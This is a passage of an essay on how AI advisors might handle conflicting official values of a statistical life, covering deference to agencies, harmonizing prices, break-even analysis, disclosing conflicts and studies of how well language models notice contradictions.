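Deference gives no answer when two bodies have equal authority, as when the EPA and the Department of Transportation issue joint rules on cars. If such a rule costs $1.3 billion and prevents 100 deaths, with no other effects, it passes a cost-benefit test at Transportation's $14.2 million per death prevented but fails at the $12 million the EPA has used in recent rules. Courts can resolve some conflicts by ranking the sources of law, as when federal law overrides state law, but neither agency outranks the other. He, Nadeem and colleagues describe another legal principle, under which neither of two provisions takes effect if they truly contradict each other. Here, that would leave the deaths unpriced. Kolt and colleagues list ways to decide whose law an AI system should follow, including the location of its servers, its developer or its user, but none of these is a sensible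 basis for pricing a death. The agencies would have to agree on a figure before the analysis starts, and an advisor that picks one before they agree is making their decision for them.

An outdated figure is easier to handle if the body that issued it explains how to update it. The EPA tells analysts to convert its VSL to the year of their analysis, so an advisor that adjusts for inflation is following the agency's instructions. The advisor must also check that the figure is still in force. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's damages cap in 2019, but GPT-5's file described the cap as valid because the judges' experiment had taken place before then. When Posner and Saran asked the model whether Kansas had a cap, it answered yes every time, which reassured them that later law had not affected their results. An AI advisor that relied on the same file today could cost a client $500,000.

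The choice is harder when the local figure is old but still official. A new survey raised New Zealand's price for preventing a road death so much that an AI advisor might reasonably suspect Britain's, which still rests on old surveys, is too low. But the advisor could not estimate by how much without new research, so it should use the official figure and mention its age.

Officials sometimes choose a figure to get a particular result. British ministers raised NICE's range partly to secure a trade deal, which removes most of the expert case for the new range. The other three arguments still apply, because the ministers had the power to decide, they answer to voters, and they published the range. An advisor working for NICE should apply the new range without presenting it as a scientific estimate of what a year of health is worth.

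The case for deference is much weaker when officials present a political choice as a technical one. Critics accuse the EPA of doing this when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air. Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026) argues that the administration's deregulation would fail any defensible analysis that included those benefits, and an article in the New York Law Journal (2026) finds it hard to avoid concluding that the agency acted in bad faith. The EPA's stated reason is scientific uncertainty. An AI advisor can't establish the agency's motives, but it can check whether the agency applies that reason evenly. The EPA did not, because it kept putting a dollar value on uncertain costs. Cecot accepts that a president may choose a policy that increases the risk of death, but thinks the president should defend that choice openly. Voters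 can't hold anyone responsible for a trade-off they can't see, so concealing it weakens the democratic argument for deference as well as the argument from expertise.

The EPA's decision also raises the question of how an advisor should defer to a body that assigns no money value to life. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988) pointed out that agencies that refuse to price lives still reveal an implied price. An advisor that used the VSL from the agency's guidelines would overrule the agency's more recent choice. One that added up only the priced effects and called the total "net benefits" would count each death as zero, which the EPA denies doing. The advisor can respect the agency's choice by listing the expected deaths beside the costs without adding the two together. It can also report the cost per death prevented and leave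 the official to decide whether that is too much.

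## The case for one figure everywhere

If every AI advisor uses the local figure, institutions will go on paying very different amounts to prevent a death. Supporters of a single figure object that more people die as a result. They assume that each death prevented counts equally, that money can move between programmes, and that the aim is to prevent as many deaths as possible. If all three assumptions hold, the last dollar each programme spends should prevent the same number of deaths on average.

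Suppose a pollution agency spends up to $14 million to prevent a death, while a road agency spends up to $2 million. Moving $14 million from the pollution agency to the road agency would prevent about seven road deaths and allow one pollution death, a net gain of about six lives. As the road agency spends more, it runs out of cheap projects and its cost per death prevented rises. The pollution agency's cost falls as it gives up its most expensive rules. Once the two costs are equal, moving more money saves no additional lives.

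In symbols, suppose the agencies spend x and y and prevent A(x) and B(y) deaths. For a fixed total budget, they prevent the most deaths when

A′(x) = B′(y)

where A′(x) and B′(y) are the numbers of deaths that one more dollar would prevent in each agency. The price of the last death prevented is 1 ÷ A′(x) in one agency and 1 ÷ B′(y) in the other, so these prices are equal too.

The argument for one figure is about what institutions actually spend to save a life, and a shared official figure does not guarantee that they spend the same amount. The EPA had a single value of a statistical life (VSL) in 2024, but it issued two rules whose implied prices per life differed by a factor of more than 250.

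The premises fit a charity evaluator better than a government. GiveWell estimates that malaria nets avert the death of a child under five for about $7,000. It compares that result with what other charities achieve by using explicit moral weights, or numbers for how much different outcomes matter. A donor who finds the comparison convincing can simply give to a different charity.

### Tengs and Graham's estimate

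The best-known attempt to measure the loss is Tammy Tengs and John Graham's 1996 estimate that 60,000 more deaths could be prevented each year. Tengs explained the method in a report for the think tank NCPA. The 185 measures together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life, based on experts' estimates of how fully the country had carried out each one.

The researchers then calculated how many years of life the same $21.4 billion would save if it went first to the measures that cost least per year of life. The total was 1,230,000 years. The money ran out at measures costing about $600,000 per year of life, so that figure in effect became the one price applied to everything.

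Such gains come from moving money to programs that save more years of life per dollar. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, while screening Black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to screening would have gained the children 192 years of life, compared with the roughly three days that money bought at the plants' rate.

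Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found a serious problem in the data. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the EPA had carried out only 11 of them, but the researchers assumed that 20 measures in the whole study had not been carried out at all. They must therefore have assumed that at least 59 environmental measures were partly or fully in place when no agency required them, and the money they reallocated may have included money that nobody was spending. Some measures were also counted more than once, including the control on phosphorus plants, which was listed five times.

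Tengs answered that, according to the experts, some companies might have adopted controls voluntarily. Heinzerling doubts that companies would volunteer for controls costing millions of dollars per life saved. Heinzerling (2002) later complained in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response* that Tengs and Graham had still not disclosed which controls they assumed companies had adopted, or how widely.

The 60,000 figure is therefore probably too high, though it is hard to tell by how much. According to Tengs, the 139 government regulations in the data cost $4.11 billion in total, so about four-fifths of the spending was outside the disputed category. The contrast between cheap measures left undone and expensive ones carried out doesn't depend on the missing rules either, since a fifth of Black newborns were not being screened.

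Heinzerling also objects that the researchers left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, which are among the main reasons for controlling pollution. They also discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so a year that someone would live 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. This makes rules against carcinogens look less effective, because they often prevent deaths decades later. Tengs defended discounting partly by arguing that without it, a government could always save more lives by investing its money and waiting. Heinzerling replies that nobody can prevent a future cancer by cleaning up after people have been exposed.

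The researchers calculated that moving money within the EPA's programmes would have produced less than 2% of the gain. More than half of the gain was in medicine, so most of it depended on moving money between institutions. Even so, when Graham told Congress that the misallocation amounted to "statistical murder", many people took this as an indictment of regulation.

### Separate budgets and different laws

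Usually no official can move money from pollution control to road safety. Companies and their customers pay for most pollution controls, so if the pollution agency drops a requirement that costs $14 million and saves one life, that life is lost and the road agency gets no money to save anyone else. An AI advisor that lowered the pollution agency's price to $2 million for the sake of consistency would therefore increase deaths. Raising the road agency's price to $14 million without raising its budget would only make more projects qualify, and it couldn't afford them.

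Legislators can move money between programmes over several years, and a large gap in costs is a good reason for them to consider it. But an advisor that assumes they have already done so will give advice that doesn't fit the government's actual budgets.

Heinzerling asks why the reallocation should stop at programmes that save lives. If the aim is to prevent as many deaths as possible, a government should cut subsidies for mining or tobacco before it cuts safety programmes. Defenders can answer that any study has to limit its scope. Still, hardly anyone wants governments or households to spend all their money on preventing deaths, so the third premise makes sense only for money already set aside for safety.

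Legislators have also rejected the aim of preventing the most deaths per dollar in some laws. Congress has waived cost-benefit analysis for certain product safety rules, including those under Reese's Law, which protects children from swallowing small batteries. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town* (Keating, 2018) gives a philosophical reason for such laws. Physical safety may be one of the basic conditions of a decent and independent life, which people owe to one another before they satisfy ordinary wants. On that view, a factory owner should make a machine safe if doing so is feasible, even if the same money would prevent more deaths elsewhere.

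Keating's point works well when safety competes with profit or convenience. It helps less when one group's safety competes with another's, as in a hospital with a fixed budget, because both groups can claim the same priority. The consistency argument is most convincing in those cases, which are also the ones where money can actually be reallocated.

### One price for rich and poor

In the usual theory, the value of a statistical life (VSL) depends on people's willingness to pay for safety, which rises with wealth. This conflicts with the premise that each death prevented counts equally. US agencies still use the same figure for everyone a rule protects. Legal Planet's *Should We Use Regulation to Reduce Inequality* (2023) defends this practice by arguing that society has a duty to devote equal resources to protecting each member's life.

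The law professor Cass Sunstein once argued for varying the figure. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Backdoor Discrimination of Cost Benefit Analysis* objects that rules protecting rich people, such as a limit on toxins in caviar, would then be stricter than rules protecting poor people. In *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Sunstein (2023) writes that a uniform figure treats people as equals and avoids the insult of putting a lower price on some lives, but can also make poor people pay more for safety than they want to.

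Whether a uniform value of a statistical life (VSL) helps poorer households depends on who pays. At a national VSL of $14 million, removing a 1 in 100,000 risk of death is worth $140, so a programme that does it for $100 per household passes a cost-benefit test, even if poorer households would be willing to pay only $40. Those households lose if a regulation adds the $100 to their rent, but gain if the government pays from general taxes. Sunstein concludes that a uniform VSL very probably helps poor people when the government subsidizes safety, but that nobody can tell whether it helps them in the case of regulations without knowing who bears the costs.

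Even the subsidy may not be the best help, because those households would rather have $100 in cash. In an earlier article, Sunstein therefore prefers to reduce inequality through income tax, though he accepts that regulation might do some good where a country lacks an adequate tax. In *Regressive Effects of Regulation*, Thomas is more critical, arguing that rules against very small risks reflect what richer households want and that poor households help to pay for them.

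In *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance*, Hemel (2022) studied these issues through a US rule on rear visibility in cars. Hemel concludes that equal VSLs make practical sense, partly because of the message unequal ones would convey and partly because agencies lack the information to do better. Hemel also warns that adjusting the analysis to help poor people can backfire by redistributing money to the rich. These are good reasons for one figure within a country, but they depend on what agencies can know and do, so they don't establish that the same figure is right for everyone.

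The problem is worse between countries. According to Courard-Hauri and Lauer, a 1995 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) valued a death at $1.5 million in a rich country, $300,000 in a middle-income one and $100,000 in a poor one. Critics called this fundamentally unfair. They have a strong case when rich countries' emissions cause the deaths, because the victims' poverty doesn't justify others taking less care. But a health ministry in a poor country, spending its own citizens' taxes, couldn't pay $1.5 million per death prevented without giving up far more valuable things. An advisor that used any single world price would be wrong in one of these cases.

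### Choosing the figure

When a single budget covers everything, it determines the common price, as the $21.4 billion did in Tengs and Graham's calculation. An AI advisor that works for separate institutions has no such budget, so it or its developer would have to choose the price.

Five prices for the same 40-year-old's death are $0.9 million at the top of NICE's range, $1.5 million in court, $2.9 million at ICER's upper limit, $12 million in recent EPA rules and $14.2 million at the Department of Transportation. The advisor could use the lowest, the median or the average. It could also weight each figure by credence, its confidence that the figure is the right one for the decision.

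William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend weighting by credence in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that people who are unsure which moral view is correct should treat that uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. Where the views share a common scale, people should weight each view's assessment of an option by their credence in that view, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. For a road safety programme, an advisor might have a credence of 40% in each agency's figure, 10% in ICER's and 5% in each of the other two.

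| Method | Common price | Programme at $2 million per death | At $5 million | At $8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $0.9 million | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Median | $2.9 million | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| Average | $6.3 million | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| Weighted by credence | $10.9 million | Approve | Approve | Approve |

Using the lowest price ensures that no institution spends more to prevent a death than it thinks is justified, but more people die as a result. The median is less sensitive to extreme figures but depends on which institutions' figures are included. Adding the US health department's $14.1 million would raise it from $2.9 million to about $7.5 million and reverse the decision on the $5 million programme. The average has the same weakness, and it also treats a court's estimate of a family's losses as if it measured willingness to pay.

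Credences can correct for this, because an advisor can give little weight to a price meant for a different question. But the result then depends mostly on the credences, and somebody has to choose them. A developer that gave ICER's figure 80% and the others 5% each would get a price of about $3.8 million from the same list.

Averaging conflicting prices can also give different results depending on how the average is taken. Suppose an advisor considers $2 million and $14 million per life equally likely to be right. The average price is $8 million. But the advisor could instead average the number of lives that $14 million is worth, which is seven at the lower price and one at the higher. That average is four lives, or $3.5 million per life. A programme that spends $5 million per death prevented would therefore pass a cost-benefit test under the first method but fail it under the second. The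 methods disagree because the first assumes that a dollar matters equally whichever price is right, while the second assumes that a life does.

Some moral views have no common scale. For those cases, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose rescaling each view so that its assessments of the options vary by the same amount. For a single yes-or-no decision, this means choosing the answer with more credence, and equal credences give a tie. Philosophers still disagree about these methods, so an advisor that harmonized prices this way would replace a dispute among institutions with a less familiar dispute among philosophers.

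### One model, one error

Institutions that set their own prices make different mistakes, whereas an error in a common price affects every institution that uses it. Reliance by many decision-makers on the same algorithm is called algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. They proved that firms can make worse hires overall when they all use one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. When two firms share a ranking, the second to choose is affected by the same errors as the first, but with its own ranking it might have found a good candidate the first firm missed.

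The proof doesn't transfer directly to prices on life, because agencies don't compete for the same candidates, but the concern about shared errors still applies. Suppose the right price is $10 million and every agency's advisor uses $7 million. Every agency then rejects measures that cost between $7 million and $10 million per death prevented. If the agencies had erred independently, some would have set their prices too high and others too low. That might not reduce the average harm, and it would bring back the inefficiency that harmonizing is meant to remove, but it would make it less likely that every agency underprotects people at once.

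Separate figures also make errors easier to notice. At the start of 2008 the Department of Transportation's VSL was less than half the EPA's, which gave anyone who compared them a reason to question the gap. A single figure allows no such comparison, and the existing US figures already share some of this weakness because they rely heavily on studies of wages for dangerous work.

The harm can also fall repeatedly on the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that systems trained on the same data are more likely to fail the same individuals. If a shared model undervalued older people's lives, an older patient could face the same bias from the hospital, the insurer and the road agency. Critics could correct the error more easily if the common figure were published and not just implied by the model's answers.

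### The price of a child's life

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) recently adopted a separate price for children's lives, then dropped it for consistency. Its April 2024 guidance valued preventing an adult's death at $13.0 million, a figure taken from the health department, and preventing a child's at $26.0 million (CPSC 2024). CPSC reports that its commissioners had approved the change by three votes to two.

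The doubling came from a review of five publications in which parents stated what they would pay to reduce risks to themselves and to their children. The value for children was 1.2 to 2.9 times the value for adults, with a midpoint of about 2. The Commission argued that one price for all ages systematically undervalues rules that protect children. It considered pricing years of life instead, which would have made an infant's death count about 1.6 times as much as an average adult's. It rejected that method partly because it had too few records of deaths at each age.

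Opponents said the evidence was too thin. Kniesner and Viscusi point to a French survey in which parents valued risks to their child at 2.6 times risks to themselves, and risks to other adults in the household at 2.5 times, so the premium may have been for family members in general and not specifically for children. One co-author of the review had advised the Commission that, until there was more research, agencies should use such adjustments only in sensitivity tests. The two dissenting commissioners added in their *Joint Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) that courts might strike down rules based on the new figure, and that those rules would then protect nobody.

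By August 2025 Feldman was leading CPSC, which announced that it was rescinding the guidance. The withdrawal took effect on 24 February 2026. The Commission wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that the guidance departed from other agencies' practice, relied on a few surveys, created an arbitrary cutoff at age 18 and invited lawsuits. It also argued that the earlier Commission had overlooked the benefits of consistency across government. In a press release, CPSC (2026) said that consistent methods give companies "clear rules of the road".

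Some of this reasoning is careless. The Commission complained that the guidance did not define a child, but in the same passage it attacked the guidance's threshold of 18. It also described the doubling as a sensitivity test, although the guidance applied it to the main estimate. It cited a court decision against its rule on window-blind cords as evidence of legal risk, but the passage it quoted concerns arithmetic mistakes, and the main estimate in that rule had used one VSL for all ages.

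The objection about evidence is stronger, and so is one about honesty. The Commission can openly give children priority, as some laws require, without building that priority into a figure that looks like a measurement. Supporters of doubling the figure for children reply that surveys do measure parents' willingness to pay more for their children's safety, though how much more is very uncertain.

The National Consumers League (2026) told senators in June that the withdrawal did not appear "grounded in evidence or morality". It criticized the agency for justifying its decision in a 411-word press release, a criticism that fits the August announcement but not the longer February notice. Its letter also suggests that the VSL did not decide the fate of the Commission's rules. Along with the August announcement, the Commission dropped a 2014 proposal on off-road vehicles with estimated net benefits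 of about $500 million a year. That estimate predated the doubling by a decade, so the higher price for children could not have inflated it.

Both sides could appeal to consistency. Commissioner Richard Trumka called the doubling a model that every agency should adopt (CPSC, 2024). If they all had, they would have shared a price of $26 million for a child's death. Since the withdrawal, they again share roughly the same price, at about half that. Consistency is a reason to prefer either outcome to a mixture, but not a reason to prefer one of them to the other.

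### Court tables in Italy and France

Italy has harmonized prices among its courts, which is easier because they all answer the same question. Judges in Milan, Rome and other cities long used separate tables of compensation for injuries and deaths, so an award could depend on where a family sued. In 2011 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, made Milan's tables the normal reference nationwide. In 2021 it criticized Milan's table for bereaved relatives, which gave judges a wide range, about €168,000 to €336,000 for the loss of a child, with no fixed steps in between. Milan's judges switched to a points system in 2022.

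Italy's insurance code called for a single national compensation table in 2005. The government issued one for serious injuries by presidential decree on 13 January 2025, and it applies to road accidents and medical malpractice from 5 March 2025. The table covers permanent disability but not the loss of a relative, so courts still rely on their own tables for deaths. Italy took two decades to harmonize even this one kind of award, although a single government had the power to do it.

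A decree of 27 March 2020 let France's justice ministry develop DataJust, an algorithm that would extract the amounts claimed, offered and awarded for personal injuries from appeal court decisions made between 2017 and 2019. The ministry wanted to produce an indicative scale for judges and to help victims and insurers settle out of court. Critics objected to the use of personal data without consent and feared that judges would start to follow the averages instead of assessing each victim. Averages would also have carried any unfairness in the old awards into new ones. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the decree in December 2021, but the ministry abandoned the project a few weeks later because it had proved too complex.

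## The case for showing the conflict

Using a common figure hides the disagreement among official prices. An AI advisor can avoid this by basing its main answer on the local figure and telling the user when another official price would change that answer. No other official price would change the answer for very cheap or very expensive measures, so the advisor needs to mention the conflict only for cases in between.

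### Finding the break-even price

Break-even analysis works out the price on life at which a decision would be just worth its cost. An advisor can use it in four steps:

1. List the official prices that answer the user's question, for the same people and the same kind of money.
2. Convert them to the same unit, the same year's money and the same discount rate.
3. Subtract the decision's other benefits from its cost, and divide by the number of deaths it should prevent. The result is the break-even price.
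4. Compare the official prices with the break-even price. If they all fall on the same side, give the answer. If they fall on both sides, tell the user which ones support the decision and which don't.

Suppose a rule costs $100 million, prevents ten deaths and has no other effects. It breaks even at $10 million per death.

| Official price | Amount per death | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | Passes |
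| HHS, central estimate | $14.1 million | Passes |
| EPA, recent rules | about $12 million | Passes |
| HHS, low estimate | $6.6 million | Fails |

The advisor could report this in two sentences: "The rule costs $10 million per death prevented. It passes at all three agencies' main figures but fails at the health department's low estimate of $6.6 million." If the rule cost $50 million in total, it would pass at every figure in the table, and the advisor could simply say so.

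The agencies' main figures lead to the same conclusion here, so the conflict comes from uncertainty within one department. In the earlier example of a joint rule on cars, at $13 million per death, the agencies' main figures led to different conclusions. Whoever builds the advisor has to decide whether to count low and high estimates as well. If they count, the advisor will report a conflict whenever the break-even price is between $6.6 million and HHS's high estimate of $21.5 million. If only the main figures count, it will do so only between $12 million and $14.2 million. The wider range produces many warnings, which users may learn to ignore, but using the narrower one hides uncertainty that HHS publishes.

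The same test works for QALYs. If the ten people are all 40 and each gains 19.5 discounted QALYs, the rule costs about $513,000 per QALY. That is between HHS's low figure of $339,000 and its central figure of $726,000, but more than three times ICER's upper limit and about 11 times the top of NICE's range. The ICER and NICE thresholds don't matter if companies pay for the rule, but if a health payer had to fund the same gain from a fixed budget, they would be the right comparison and the programme would fail.

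A careless advisor is most likely to make a mistake at the second step. Kearsley also gives a low figure of $562,000 per QALY, which uses a 7% discount rate, so the rule's cost should be calculated at 7% too. At that rate each person gains only 11.7 discounted QALYs, so the rule costs about $855,000 per QALY and still fails. Comparing the $562,000 with the rule's $513,000 cost per QALY makes it appear to pass because the two figures use different discount rates.

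The number of deaths prevented may be as uncertain as the price. If the rule could prevent between seven and 15 deaths, the break-even price ranges from $14.3 million at seven deaths to $6.7 million at 15. At seven deaths, the rule costs more than it is worth even at Transportation's figure. An advisor that varied only the price would wrongly suggest that the answer depends on the price alone.

### The arguments for disclosure

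If a system reports only that a rule passes, the official reading the report may not realize that the result depended on a choice of price. Adding that the rule fails at $6.6 million lets the official make that choice and take responsibility for it. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) describes weighing effects that nobody can price as basically a value judgment for the president and the president's appointees, and presents break-even analysis as a way for analysts to help them make it.

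Disclosing the conflict also lets other people challenge the price. While the EPA's air office was using a lower value than the agency's guidelines recommended, critics could object only after someone had found the discrepancy. If each analysis had given both results, they could have seen it from the start.

Break-even analysis needs no official price, so it also works for an agency that has stopped pricing deaths, as the EPA has for air pollution. The Congressional Research Service found that some US agencies had already used the VSL in break-even analyses, and others had used it to rule out an option.

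However, an official can't decide on a rule from its break-even price alone. Sunstein, who favours break-even analysis for benefits that agencies cannot quantify, suggests three ways to make it more useful. Agencies can look for upper or lower bounds on the missing value, compare it with values they have already set, or identify what information they would need. For example, if a rule breaks even only when preventing a broken leg is worth $20 million, an official can reject it without knowing the exact value, because preventing a broken leg must be worth less than the VSL.

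The method also needs an estimate of how many deaths a rule would prevent, and often there isn't one. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) reports that of 30 major US rules the White House reviewed in the 2023 fiscal year, 36.7% left either costs or benefits unquantified. Without an estimate, an advisor could say only how many deaths the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. At $14.2 million per death, a rule costing $100 million would have to prevent at least eight.

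### Presenting the range of reasonable views

Some researchers want AI systems to present a range of views on contested questions in general. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, described three ways for a language model to reflect people's differing values. It could present all the reasonable answers, which they called Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable opinions. It could adopt whatever viewpoint the user specifies. Or it could give each answer as often as people in some population do. They thought the first approach suited advice, because models were giving confident but inconsistent advice that influenced people's judgments.

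Using the local figure is like answering from a specified viewpoint. Showing the conflict is a form of Overton pluralism, in which a system presents the range of reasonable answers. Sampling answers in proportion to how common they are in a population would work badly for prices, because two officials who asked the same question could get different figures and neither would know why.

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. By this standard, an advisor can leave out the EPA's unadjusted 2006 figure, because it is out of date and not a rival view. They also warn against false balance, which means giving a poorly supported view the same prominence as a well-supported one, and suggest stating how much support each answer has. An advisor can do that by calling $6.6 million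 the bottom of HHS's range instead of presenting it as equal to the central estimate.

AI models have not been good at covering the range of views on contested questions. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 1,208 Americans write down their views on such questions and rate how well eight models' answers represented them. A model covered a viewpoint if the people who held it felt, on average, at least mostly represented. Individual models covered only 35% to 41% of viewpoints, and choosing the best of the eight answers for each viewpoint would have raised coverage to only 69%. These models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. But the study also found that models with less apparent political slant tended to cover fewer viewpoints. Although that comparison involved only seven models, it suggests that a neutral tone is not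 evidence of a complete answer.

Adding more views can also make an answer worse. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, points out that a model can produce diverse answers that no relevant group supports. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test of how well models tell opinions apart, found that models overestimate the number of viewpoints. An advisor could easily make this mistake with prices by counting HHS's price per death and the equivalent price per life year as two opinions. But official prices are easier to survey than moral opinions, because most of the bodies that set them also publish them.

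### Tragic choices

Legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argued in *Tragic Choices* (1978) that societies have reasons to keep official prices on human life vague. A country that could afford more dialysis machines but doesn't buy them has decided that some patients will die, which contradicts its belief that life is beyond price. To live with this contradiction, societies obscure the choice by leaving it to juries that give no reasons, to lotteries, or to doctors who describe it as purely medical. Eventually people see which value each method sacrifices, and the society moves on to another method.

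Dialysis in the United States shows how public exposure can change the rationing of care. In the early 1960s, a Seattle committee whose members mostly had no medical training chose which patients would get treatment, partly by judging their worth to the community. A 1962 article in *Life* magazine made the committee notorious. In 1972, Congress extended Medicare to almost everyone with kidney failure. One interpretation is that openness made rationing intolerable, so Congress spent heavily on one disease while patients with others got no such guarantee. Another is that openness ended an indefensible practice and saved many lives.

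Vagueness also does harm, usually to the people who would have objected. The families of patients whom the Seattle committee rejected gained little from other people's belief that life is priceless. Calabresi and Bobbitt also valued honesty and did not treat evasion as harmless. The objection comes too late for most of the prices in this debate, because the agencies, NICE and ICER have already published them. It is stronger for implied prices, such as the one behind an insurer's approval rule, but an advisor can show that price to the managers responsible for the rule without telling the patient.

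### Taboo trade-offs and angry jurors

People may also punish anyone seen weighing lives against money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found that people respond with moral outrage to "taboo trade-offs", which put a price on something sacred, and then feel a need to reaffirm their own values.

Overcoming Bias' *Automatic Norms* describes one of the experiments, in which 228 people each read a story about Robert, a hospital director. In some versions Robert could save either Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or another child. In others he could save Johnny or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. The stories also varied in what Robert chose and whether the decision was easy or took a long time. Readers thought better of Robert for agonizing over the two children, but worse of him for agonizing over the money, even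 if he ended up saving Johnny. An official who asks for a break-even price could look like the Robert who agonized over the money.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi found a similar reaction in mock jurors. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, nearly 500 people eligible for jury service considered a car accident in which the manufacturer either had or hadn't compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefits. Even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. If the company followed government practice and used a higher value of life, the jurors punished it more, apparently because they used the larger number as a starting point for their awards. A later article, *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi 2002), reports that awards varied with how the company presented its analysis, and that mock jurors could not or would not follow instructions meant to produce economically efficient awards.

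MacCoun points out in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that the Ford Pinto case makes Viscusi's results less surprising. In the 1970s the public learned that Ford had decided against an $11 change to the car that would have reduced the risk of fire. According to the Cato Institute's *Pricing Lives*, a review of a book by Viscusi, Ford had valued each burn death at $200,000, based on court awards. In 1991 the law professor Gary Schwartz instead traced the figure to the federal road-safety regulator, which would mean that the number that disgraced Ford was an official price on life.

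In *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions*, Viscusi suggests that verdicts like these may have led car companies to avoid analysing risks at all, and links this to General Motors' failure to deal with faulty ignition switches. He recommends that companies use the VSL and that the law give those that do a safe harbour, meaning some protection from punishment. Without one, a company that has an AI advisor record break-even prices creates evidence that a plaintiff's lawyer could read to a jury.

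This is a serious drawback of showing the conflict, but it matters more in some settings than in others. The jurors were judging companies that might have profited from leaving a danger in place, whereas a transport ministry keeps no profit from a road it leaves unsafe. Tetlock's results also suggest a better way to present the choice. If the $1 million would otherwise treat other sick children, Robert is choosing between children, which people accept as tragic. An advisor can similarly tell a hospital what else the money would do for patients, as long as it would really be spent on them. Outrage is also sometimes justified. Ford's critics were right that $200,000 was far too little, and they could say so only because the figure had become public.

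### Whether people use ranges well

A user who sees several prices can pick the one that gives the desired answer. In the example, an opponent of the rule will quote $6.6 million and a supporter $14.2 million. A 2017 study of ranges by Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues supports this concern. People who saw only the two ends of a range tended to assume the most likely values were the ones that fitted their existing beliefs. The effect was weaker when they had clearer information about which values were most likely.

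Language models may make the problem worse. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints when they had information about the user's beliefs. An official who tells an AI advisor that a rule looks too expensive might therefore see only the prices at which the rule's costs exceed its benefits.

Officials can still pick a convenient price when the advisor hides the range, and hiding it keeps others from noticing. The EPA's air office, for example, chose its lower figure without using a chatbot. An institution can limit this by fixing the list of prices before anyone knows the result, having the advisor show all of them every time, and keeping the local figure as the default, so that officials who depart from it have to explain why.

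Nobody seems to have tested whether showing conflicting prices on life leads to better decisions. Studies of showing people other kinds of uncertainty are moderately encouraging. In a 2012 experiment by Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, people decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Those who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, in which giving a numerical range around a statistic reduced trust in it only slightly.

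Officials may benefit less from being shown the uncertainty. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers responding to evidence about development programmes paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. A price on life also can't be checked against an outcome the way a frost forecast can be checked against the night's temperature. So an advisor should probably state that the rule passes at one figure and fails at another, rather than only print a range and expect the official to interpret it.

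### Emergencies

Paramedics and intensive-care doctors can't stop to compare prices. If someone's heart stops and nobody gives CPR, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% for each minute that defibrillation is delayed. Showing a message about conflicting thresholds could delay treatment and cause more deaths than using any one of the thresholds.

The advisor should show the conflict before a crisis, to the people who write the rules. A committee can see that ventilators would go to different patients under a rule based on lives saved than under one based on life years, and then settle on one rule. During the crisis, the advisor applies that rule and keeps a record for later review. Publishing the rule in advance also lets the public object. Because Alabama's 2010 ventilator plan was public, advocates could challenge it in the first weeks of the pandemic over its treatment of people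 with intellectual disabilities. They might have done so ten years earlier if the state had pointed out how its plan differed from others.

Few of the decisions in this debate are too urgent for someone to read two sentences about the conflict. An agency takes months to write a rule, and even a 30-day deadline leaves enough time.

### Whether models notice conflicts

An advisor can report a conflict only if it notices one, and recent tests suggest that models often don't. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, took the documents for 11 legal reviews and changed certain numbers in some files but not others, creating 73 contradictions. They then asked three models to report anything alarming in the documents. A single agent flagged 16% of the contradictions, an agent that could delegate work to other agents flagged 24%, and an agent that had to delegate flagged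 13%.

The models often failed to flag contradictions even when they had seen both numbers. Single agents read both in 50% of cases, three times as often as they reported a problem. Requiring agents to delegate raised the share of cases in which both numbers were read to 69%, but the reading agents' summaries left out so much that both numbers reached the lead agent in only 24% of cases. Results were better when one agent had read both numbers than when two agents had each read one. An advisor that sends one agent to read the EPA's guidance and another to read the Transportation Department's could therefore miss a difference that would be obvious in a single table.

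The three models were GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, none of them its developer's strongest, and the task was harder than comparing a few known figures. But other researchers have found similar failures:

- Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, gave three open-weight models a stored user preference that contradicted a developer's standard procedure. In 89% of 1,383 runs, the model said nothing about the contradiction. Which instruction it followed depended partly on which came later in the text.
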